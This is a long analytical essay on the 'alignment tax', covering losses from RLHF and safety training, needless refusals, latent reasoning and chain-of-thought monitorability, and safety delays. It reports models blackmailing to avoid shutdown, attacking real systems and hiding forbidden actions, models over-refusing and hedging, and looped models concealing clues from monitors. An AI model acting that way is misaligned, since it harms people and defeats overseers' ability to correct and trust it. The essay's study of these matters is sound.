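Cotton-Barratt expected the alignment tax to start low, and researchers have been measuring the early part of his curve since 2021. They usually give a developer's model the same tests before and after alignment training, and count any fall in its scores as a performance cost.

### The first measurements, 2021–2022

The oldest experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used models far weaker than today's. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tried a method that took very little effort. They wrote 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before every request so that the model would continue in the same way. Their models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters.

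On two tests of Python programming, the conversations made the small models significantly worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a language test called Lambada, models of every size did slightly worse, but this loss hardly mattered because changes in the test's formatting affected the scores much more than the conversations did.

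The scores don't reflect how much of the models' reading space the conversations took up. The models could read only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the conversations used more than half of them. Askell and colleagues freed this space by training a model to behave as if the conversations were there, but people who compared the two versions preferred the one that read the conversations about 53% of the time. The researchers also warned that heavier alignment methods might carry a higher alignment tax.

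OpenAI used a more elaborate method for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, 2022) describes it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. It used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

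RLHF made the model worse at answering questions about a passage, choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, and translating French into English. To reduce the damage, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The model then had to maximise, roughly,

reward − *β* × (drift from the model before reinforcement learning) + *γ* × (success at predicting pretraining text).

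The last term helps the model retain what it learned in pretraining. It reduced the performance losses on every test, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues a text. The model still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising *β* to keep the model closer to its starting point worked less well, because the model earned much less reward and its reading scores never fully recovered.

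Most customers probably didn't notice the remaining losses. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. But a company translating French contracts had a reason to prefer the unaligned model.

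The training also took little computing power. The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT used about 65 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3 had used 3,640, so InstructGPT added about 1.8%. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, which would mean that most of the money went on people and experiments.

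InstructGPT lost little capability partly because OpenAI didn't train it to refuse harmful requests. The contractors put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so the finished model usually did what users asked even when it was harmful. If a user told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The figures therefore measure the capability lost by training a model to follow instructions, but not any lost by training it to refuse harmful ones.

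In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic paid people to chat with models and choose the more helpful of two answers. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two. RLHF on both sets of choices lowered the scores of small models on a wide range of tests, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on every language test except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz.

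Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment training causes essentially no loss of capability in large models, and warned that experiments on small models alone could mislead researchers. They also noted that the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better.

The measured alignment tax on programming depends on the baseline. RLHF made the 52-billion-parameter programming model somewhat better than the same model without it, which looks like a negative tax. But giving the original model a prompt with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF, so the tax is small but positive for a customer who knows how to write a good prompt.

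According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), later research on RLHF by Lin and colleagues still found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, but a slight loss remained.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

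From late 2024, developers released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training could badly damage these models. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable responses.

The researchers compared two sets of training responses. SafeChain gives a long chain of thought about each harmful question, while DirectRefusal gives the same short piece of reasoning every time, followed by a refusal. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME), difficult science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500), and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

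| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight graphics chips and wiped out everything the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores by only seven points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Its drop on MATH500 looks small, but the model made 50% more mistakes on that test. The AIME figures are less reliable because that test has only 30 questions, so the drop from 40% to 30% amounts to three questions.

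These models were well above the size at which Bai and colleagues saw the tax disappear, so size alone doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. The training method probably matters more. DirectRefusal trains the model on a thousand examples of thinking briefly and stopping, which is a very poor way to approach competition mathematics. The researchers also trained on safety examples alone, whereas OpenAI had mixed in other text to stop InstructGPT from forgetting what it had learned.

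Huang and colleagues thought that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second, but their results for two other models suggest that the safety gained for a given loss of ability varies. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by one point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO32B's score by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

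The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues disputed this. The results may differ because a model loses less performance when the safety examples resemble its own writing. The SafeChain data came from a model related to DeepSeek32B, the model that lost only one point.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this explanation by rewriting safety examples to match what the model would naturally produce. In two comparisons, reasoning accuracy was 30.2% and 21.2% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Models lost more reasoning accuracy when the examples differed more from their natural output. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instead has the model write its own safety examples, with some steering towards refusal, and reports a good trade-off between safety and reasoning on two families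 of open models.

An improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is not the same as having no tax. If safety training cuts a model's accuracy from 60% to 30%, a method that brings it back to 45% is much better, but the model has still lost a quarter of its original ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the stricter comparison. If *J*(*θ*₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J*(*θ*) its performance afterwards, the tax is

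max(0, *J*(*θ*₀) − *J*(*θ*)).

The method is meant to reduce the tax to zero by first teaching the model to reason about safety, then choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check. Under this definition, the tax cannot be negative because any improvement counts as zero.

AI can now independently find alignment methods that do little harm to a model's general capability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). It proposed training methods and tried each for about half an hour on one graphics chip. The best methods significantly reduced the problems while "largely preserving general capability", and also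 worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

So the large losses in *Safety Tax* seem to result more from crude training than from safety training in general. Carelessly training a reasoning model on a thousand refusals can still badly damage it, but developers can apparently preserve most of its ability by choosing the data carefully.

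### Needless refusals

Tests of mathematics and science contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse, so the figures above mostly leave out needless refusals. For some customers, these refusals may be the main loss of performance. Suppose that 2% of all requests sound dangerous but are harmless, and that a model refuses a quarter of them. It needlessly refuses 0.5% of requests overall. But if half of a toxicologist's questions are of this kind, the model refuses one in eight of all the questions the toxicologist asks, and the toxicologist will probably look for another model.

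Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness behind such refusals. When they trained a preference model (the model that supplies the reward in RLHF) only on harmlessness, it did much worse than chance at choosing the more helpful answer, presumably because it had learned to rate answers that avoid the subject as best. Training on both goals mostly solved the problem, and the conflict was smaller in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

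Caution can also make a model's answer useless even when the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI's contractors rewarded InstructGPT for admitting uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was why it sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

People also disagree about which refusals are needless. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question is a request for "the f word in spanish". Refusing improves the model's safety score, but somebody learning Spanish might have a good reason to ask. Part of the measured gain in safety may therefore be a loss for users that accuracy tests don't detect.

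More refusals don't necessarily make a model much safer, either. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both behaved safely every time the harmful request appeared openly in a long text. When the model had to piece the request together from fragments scattered through the text, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. The paper warns that this kind of training may also make models less willing to answer harmless questions, so ordinary users can lose useful answers while a determined attacker still gets unsafe ones.

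### Does alignment training pay for itself?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from the company AE Studio, argues that alignment has made nearly all leading models more capable, and that GPT-4 is far more useful than the raw model underneath it. It adds that every major laboratory uses RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because a company that didn't use it would fall behind. The post's other main example is OpenAI's o1, whose training it describes as rewarding each step of the reasoning and not just the answer. It credits this training with better reasoning and a fourfold improvement on a difficult jailbreak test.

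This is strong evidence that some alignment methods are good for business, but weaker evidence that safety has no downside, because RLHF trains models to be helpful and harmless at the same time. One commenter doubted that a model would become less capable if human raters were told to reward only helpfulness, and thought customers might well like it better. On this view, the benefits of RLHF come from training for helpfulness, and training for harmlessness still has a downside.

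The experiments by Bai and colleagues fit this view fairly well. Their helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers, so harmlessness training added protection that helpfulness training didn't. Models trained for both were still very helpful, which suggests that adding harmlessness training took little capability away from large models. AE Studio replied that refusals are a minor part of what separates GPT-4 from its raw version. That is true, but a rival can copy everything else and leave the refusals out.

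Another commenter asked what else the money could have bought. Suppose a million dollars of alignment research improves a product by two points on some test, and a million dollars of ordinary research would improve it by five. The product gets better, but by three points less than it could have. AE Studio answered that alignment research might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a capability, which is possible but would have to be shown case by case.

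A third commenter made the most important objection, which is that people use "alignment tax" for two different quantities. One is how much alignment work reduces a product's usefulness. The other is how much harder it is to build a world-transforming AI that is safe than one that is dangerous. The first can be negative while the second is large. For example, RLHF might please every customer, while making sure that a much stronger AI never tries to take power requires another three years of research, a need that customers can't detect by comparing chatbots.

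AE Studio accepted this distinction. We can't infer from the success of RLHF whether anyone can find a method that both improves performance and makes much stronger AI safe.

### What today's price buys

Alignment training has reduced capability little so far. This is a reason to expect similarly small losses from aligning much stronger AI only if today's training produces the kind of alignment that stronger AI will need. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which has studied how far its own training carries over to new situations.

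In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced most of this behavior to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chatting, but it didn't carry over well to models that could send emails and use other tools on their own.

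The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such examples.

The researchers then tried a quite different kind of example, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Just 3 million tokens of this worked as well on the tests as the earlier 85 million, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. For comparison, Askell and colleagues pretrained their models on 400 billion tokens in 2021, so the training itself took very little compute. The results depended on the choice of examples. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the advice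 to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19%.

A model can do well on a safety test and still be poorly aligned in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in a blackmail test, because Anthropic had trained it on similar dilemmas. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which also passed the test. Judged by their blackmail scores alone, the two models would seem equally aligned. This problem affects every figure for the alignment tax that relies on a safety test similar to the training data, probably including the harmful-answer rates in *Safety Tax*.

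Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training generalises well, but developers evidently can't count on it, and they often learn where their training failed only after a model misbehaves.

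People may also be unable to judge the work of stronger AI, and RLHF depends on somebody recognising the better answer. Leike expected developers to need new techniques once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman AI. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers had a public test for every problem they worked on, but nobody has such a test for a plan that no human understands.

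Kutasov and colleagues said they had no systematic evidence of how their methods would scale, though they had applied them to every new Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, took a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), writing that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

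The measurements therefore support the low-tax thesis only if developers can align stronger models by improving current methods. In that case, the performance loss will probably stay small, as it has for large models whenever the training was done well. If current methods stop working, developers will need methods that nobody has invented yet, and we can't infer the performance loss from those methods by measuring InstructGPT's.

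## What developers give up by restricting designs

Researchers can measure how much performance a model loses through safety training by testing it before and after the training. They usually can't do this for a design restriction, because the developer never builds the system it has ruled out. To find out what it lost, the developer would have to train the forbidden design at full scale, as carefully as it trains its usual one.

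Small experiments are the best substitute, but they can underrate the forbidden design because engineers have spent years improving the usual one. Comparisons with a rival's product are also unreliable, because it will differ in many other ways. The restriction with the most evidence is a requirement that AI systems reason in readable words.

### Written and latent reasoning

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. To solve a longer problem, it writes intermediate results and reads them back as input. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this chain of thought to a scratchpad. Developers can also read the scratchpad, and OpenAI has caught misbehaviour during training by doing so.

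A model that reasons in latent states leaves out the writing. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) expresses the difference in two equations. A step of written reasoning is

*y*ₜ₊₁ = Decode(Transform(*x*ₜ, *S*ₜ)),

and a step of latent reasoning is

*z*ₜ₊₁ = Transform(*z*ₜ, *S*ₜ).

Transform is the network's computation, *S*ₜ is what the model has stored from earlier steps, and Decode turns the result into a word. Without Decode, the result stays a list of numbers and goes straight into the next step.

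Decoding a model's internal state into words discards a lot of information. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) passes on at most 15 bits with each token it writes, while an internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers could hold more than 65,000 bits. Much of that information may be useless, but its loss is the first argument in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* for latent reasoning, which is reasoning in internal states, nicknamed "neuralese". The main counterargument is that models already reason so well in words that developers would need a lot of training to get anything better.

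Latent reasoning also has a theoretical advantage on some problems. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that it can do parallel computation more efficiently than a written chain, which takes one step after another. But according to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), written reasoning is better at exact work such as arithmetic, while latent reasoning is better at keeping several possibilities open.

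There are two main ways to build such a model. In one, the model takes its final internal state back in as input, in place of the next word. In the other, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, the model runs the same layers several times before it produces each word. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between words. For example, one version of Ouro, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so each word passes through 192.

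Researchers have tried to define the restriction precisely enough for a developer to follow. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes limiting the longest chain of computation that a model can complete without passing through something readable. In an ordinary model, the length of this chain is roughly the number of layers, regardless of how long the answer is. If a model with 100 layers fed its internal state back 50 times before writing anything, the chain would be about 5,000 layers long.

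In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this measure that a company can calculate before training from the planned architecture, training recipe and way of running the model. They want developers to report it. Its value has grown slowly in openly released models, mostly in line with the number of layers.

The effect of a rule against unreadable reasoning depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many words at once and then revises them. If its unfinished drafts count as unreadable, all the rounds of revision form one long unreadable chain. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found the model about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, so excluding it for its drafts might have had little benefit.

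### What latent reasoning gains

Several latent methods now come close to written reasoning on school mathematics problems and take much less time. The first three results in the table are from *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), which timed complete answers on one graphics chip. The last is from *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), which timed only the reasoning.

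| Latent method | Accuracy, as a share of written reasoning's | Speed, compared with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 94% | 2.0 times |
| PCCoT | 91% | 3.9 times |
| FLaRe | 97% | 3.9 times |
| LOTUS | 99.6% | 6.8 times |

LOTUS solved 68.13% of the problems after 141 milliseconds of thinking, compared with 68.41% after 964 milliseconds for written reasoning. On a harder set of problems, LOTUS was two percentage points behind.

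The experiments that showed the fourfold speed-up used models with at most a few billion parameters, on problems that leading models solve easily, so the result may not carry over to leading models. If it did, and if time saved meant compute saved, a developer who gave up the speed-up would be six months to a year behind, at the rates Genewein and colleagues give for falling running costs.

Latent reasoning looks much less attractive when researchers hold training compute equal. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models that ran the same number of layers for each word. Some had a separate set of parameters for every layer, while others looped through a smaller set two, four or eight times. The researchers described a looped model's effective size as

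*N*(once) + *r*^*φ* × *N*(rec),

where *N*(once) is the number of parameters the model uses once, *N*(rec) is the number in the loop, and *r* is how many times it runs the loop. If *φ* were 1, running a block of layers four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If *φ* were 0, the repeats would be worthless.

The measured *φ* was 0.46, so four runs through a block are worth 1.9 different blocks but take as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. On this measure, a developer who gives up looping loses nothing and saves compute.

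One reason to use a looped model is to save memory. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters that achieved up to 87.5% of the quality of an ordinary model twice its size. They matched it with ordinary models on parameters and training data but not on compute, so the comparison is most useful to a company that is short of memory. Looped models also do relatively better at reasoning than at recalling facts. In earlier comparisons at equal compute, which Schwethelm and colleagues summarise, looped models caught up with or overtook ordinary ones on reasoning tests. A looped model may also need to write fewer words before it answers, which would save computation even if each word takes just as much.

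These results also illustrate how hard it is to estimate what a developer loses by forbidding a design. When Schwethelm and colleagues added extra channels for passing information between loops, *φ* rose from 0.46 to 0.65, so four runs became equivalent to about 2.5 blocks. Some earlier looped designs had also broken down during training unless engineers chose the settings very carefully. Prairie and colleagues largely fixed this by limiting how much the model's internal state could grow from one loop to the next. A developer who had estimated the loss from a ban on looping a year earlier would have based the estimate on a worse design.

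### Fixed and growing costs

A design restriction causes a fixed loss in performance if the forbidden design is better than the permitted ones by the same factor at every scale. The loss grows if the forbidden design would have kept improving faster than the permitted ones.

Suppose two designs are forbidden. The first would always need only a quarter of the compute that the permitted design needs. The second is no more efficient than the permitted design at first, but its advantage grows by 30% a year, so it would be 1.3 times as efficient after one year, 3.7 times after five, and almost 14 times after ten. The second would overtake the first after about five years, but a developer who tested both today would find that only the first was more efficient than the permitted design.

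Most of the evidence on latent reasoning suggests a fixed performance penalty. In experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues, models that looped four times scored 0.05–0.08 higher than ordinary ones on a standard measure of prediction error. When the researchers used about 20 times more compute than in their largest earlier runs, the gap was 0.061, so the looped models had not started to catch up.

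More loops don't seem to help indefinitely either. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that one extra loop was best for a programming model. Combining looping with written reasoning improved the model by more than the sum of their separate gains. A developer who banned looping would lose that combination but keep most of what makes reasoning models good.

Two older latent reasoning methods fell further behind written reasoning as researchers moved to larger models, while LOTUS stayed within 1.5 points of it. With a third older method, Coconut, training could collapse.

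The best evidence for a growing cost is from Prairie and colleagues, who found that when a model's size is fixed, the best number of loops rises with training compute. Running a finished model through more loops brought smaller and smaller gains that eventually levelled off. Looping could therefore become more valuable as training compute grows, but only if memory limits kept developers from building larger models.

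A developer who avoids latent reasoning today probably has a fixed and fairly modest disadvantage. But nobody outside the leading companies has tested this with a model anywhere near the frontier, and a better latent method could change this conclusion within months.

### Whether anyone has adopted it

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a position paper on keeping models' written reasoning useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes such monitoring as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. The researchers acknowledged that it is imperfect and will miss some misbehaviour. They recommended that it be studied further, that it receive investment alongside other safety methods, and that leading developers consider how their design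 decisions affect it.

This is a fairly weak request, since developers need only consider the loss of readable reasoning. A company could do that, decide the efficiency was worth more, and still have followed the advice.

By the autumn of 2026, no leading developer was known to have replaced written reasoning with latent reasoning, but OpenAI had reportedly taken a small step towards it. The Information reported in September that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the technique as a way to use less computing power on each request, which was commercially attractive when many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models.

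Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little reasoning without writing it out. As Hashim notes, Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, but a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 should still have to write out much of its reasoning.

With Astra, a leading company has built the forbidden design. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's ability comes from looping, or how much looping harmed monitoring, because the model also differs from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in training data, size and training methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed this to the model's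 greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the drop but argues that the drop is too large for that to be the only cause.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping more directly. They ran small Ouro models with four, six and eight loops and measured how often the written reasoning revealed a clue that had influenced the answer. When they instructed the models to conceal the clue, extra loops made monitoring harder on three of eight kinds of task. In the worst case, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores on the other five changed little, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These results fit OpenAI's claim that a small amount of recurrence did limited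 damage, but they give developers a reason not to add much more.

Companies may give up least if a design is banned before they depend on it. Alex Mallen, a researcher whose reaction appears in *Astra is hard to monitor*, worried that large groups of AI agents might eventually communicate in latent states because it was more efficient, and that returning to ordinary language would then be very expensive.

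### The monitorability tax

OpenAI has measured something else developers give up to keep reasoning checkable, even when every available model reasons in words. For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), its researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. They then gave all the models the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and programming, and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal levels of capability.

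A large model that thinks briefly can often match a smaller model that thinks for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor because it writes down more of its reasoning, but it uses more compute to answer. OpenAI calls this extra compute a *monitorability tax*. If the developer won't spend more compute, the tax can take the form of slightly lower capability instead.

Suppose a large model uses 10 units of compute per thousand words and needs a thousand words to solve a problem. A smaller model uses 4 units per thousand words but needs 4,000 words. The smaller model uses 16 units instead of 10, so the tax is 60%. If its budget is also 10 units, it has to stop after 2,500 words and will get some answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

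This is an ordinary performance cost, and a company can measure it because it has both models, whereas it can't measure the cost of a forbidden architecture. The tax also includes the time customers spend waiting for the longer answer, which OpenAI left out. The researchers trained each model only once and tested its capability only on the kinds of subject it was trained for, so the cost in other work might be quite different.

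Developers can reduce the tax by asking for more reasoning only when they need it. OpenAI found that follow-up questions about how a model had reached its answer made monitoring more effective. If a company did this for 2% of answers, and each follow-up used as much compute as the original answer, the average overhead would be 2%. But developers also have to monitor the reasoning. OpenAI monitors every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute.

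Keeping reasoning readable restricts training methods as well as architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what its models write in their chains of thought, so that they have less incentive to hide bad ideas. The company therefore gives up the chance to improve the reasoning by training it directly. Nobody has published an estimate of the resulting loss. The restriction is also becoming harder to maintain because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages.

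Refusing to use latent architectures may also be less useful than it used to be, because ordinary models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that models like GPT-5.5 could answer, without written reasoning, half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If the trend continued for five years, it would be over an hour and a half, and a developer that had avoided latent architectures could still have a model that did the equivalent of an hour of human thinking without writing it down.

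A strict limit on unwritten reasoning would then hold developers back more over time, even if the effect of a ban on looping stayed constant. To keep the limit at three minutes, developers would eventually have to give up the larger ordinary models that can exceed it. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models are aligned, but it hasn't defined the limit.

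### AI that only answers questions

Another proposed restriction is to build tool AIs, which give people information, instead of agent AIs, which choose actions and carry them out. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this would be a severe handicap. Branwen's economic argument is that a system that waits for a person to approve each step will be slower and more expensive. The more original argument is that agents also learn better. Deciding which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem is a kind of action, so a system that learns to make these choices well will become more intelligent than one that can't.

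Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works. An AI that chooses each test can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it needs ten tests. An AI that has to learn from randomly chosen doses will typically need several hundred. With a million doses, the first needs 20 tests and the second needs hundreds of thousands. Because the handicap grows with the size of the problem, preventing an AI from choosing its own tests closes off a line of improvement.

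However, an AI can choose a test without being able to carry it out. If the tool recommends each dose and a technician does the test, the laboratory still needs only ten tests, plus the technician's time. The cost is then much closer to fixed. This works less well for choices the AI makes thousands of times a second, such as which line of reasoning to follow next, because nobody could approve each one.

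Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a non-agentic design called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One of its two parts would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would give probabilities, so that the system stayed uncertain when several theories fitted the evidence. People could use it for scientific research, including research on building safer AI.

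Bengio and colleagues also proposed using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if the probability was too high. This partly answers Gwern's argument, because developers could keep their agents. But they would have to run a second system capable of evaluating the agent's actions, exchanging a design-restriction cost for a performance cost. Whether the performance cost is fixed depends on whether the guardrail has to grow as fast as the agent.

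The market has so far moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. Pachocki describes current models as operating computers, working with one another and carrying out research projects. Customers evidently want agents, but we don't know how much worse a well-funded alternative would be, because nobody has built a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading agents.

### Understanding the whole system

MIRI's requirement that developers understand how their whole system works is stricter than either of these. Nobody building a leading model comes close to meeting it, so a developer who followed it in 2026 would have to give up every leading model. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Researchers can identify small mechanisms in a large network, but they can't fully describe how it behaves overall, and large training runs sometimes surprise the people who planned them.

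Developers almost certainly give up more by restricting designs as time passes. OpenAI concluded around 2017 that its results kept improving with more compute, and Pachocki believes that most new algorithms since then were discovered while scaling up. If he is right, a developer who gives up large neural networks also gives up the main source of improvement. The widening gap between the LSTM and the Transformer is a mild precedent, since both are neural networks that learn in much the same way. A system in which people understood every important part would presumably have to differ from the Transformer much more than the LSTM does.

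Nobody can yet say how much developers would give up by using only readable systems, because no readable system does the same work as an unreadable one, even slowly. If no readable system could do that work, however much time and money developers spent, the alignment tax would be infinite in Byrnes's sense. A project that needed only one pivotal act would still need a readable system able to perform it.

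Better tools for reading networks could greatly reduce what developers give up. If researchers could explain what a large network was computing, developers could meet MIRI's requirement and keep using such networks, though they would have to inspect them. The same applies to restrictions on latent reasoning. Pachocki hopes to combine the reading of written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity. If those monitors became reliable enough, a developer could let its models reason in numbers instead of words and still check that reasoning.

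## How much delay alignment and safety testing cause

When a company says it has delayed a model for safety, it may mean that it will finish the model later, release it to the public later, or restrict how its own staff use it. This ambiguity complicates measuring delay, which ought to be easier than measuring the value of a forbidden design because companies announce dates. Yudkowsky's proposition, that a careful project needs at least 50% more time or two more years, concerns only finishing later.

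Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March, lets its engineers use it from 2 March and releases it on 1 June. Customers wait three months, but the engineers can use the model to start building the next one on 2 March, so the next model is delayed by only one day. If the company instead stopped all training until June, the next model would be three months late, even if the current one went on sale immediately.

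News reports sometimes confuse a delay in starting training with a delay in release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, covered Anthropic's decision to postpone the start of training for its next Claude model, but the article's summary describes this as a delay of the model's release.

Whether a wait counts towards the delay Yudkowsky described also depends on the reason for it. A company that withholds a model because criminals might misuse it may already have a finished, aligned model. But if it withholds the model because the model doesn't stay within the limits it was given, the wait counts, because the company hasn't finished an aligned AI yet.

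### From GPT-3 to shorter testing

Leike estimated that going from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one took nine months for GPT-3 and three months by late 2022. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* he listed seven steps that OpenAI had to do in order, from collecting requests to having people evaluate the result. Most steps needed some debugging. The time fell because OpenAI could reuse much of its data and code.

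A nine-month delay would satisfy Yudkowsky's rule for any careless project that takes up to 18 months. But a careless company would have done most of this work anyway, since customers preferred models that followed instructions. Alignment alone must therefore have caused a shorter delay, for which Leike gave no figure.

He also warned that the improvement might not last, because more capable models would need new techniques. Developers would need other AI systems to help with the evaluation, and in 2022 they were still building the tools for that.

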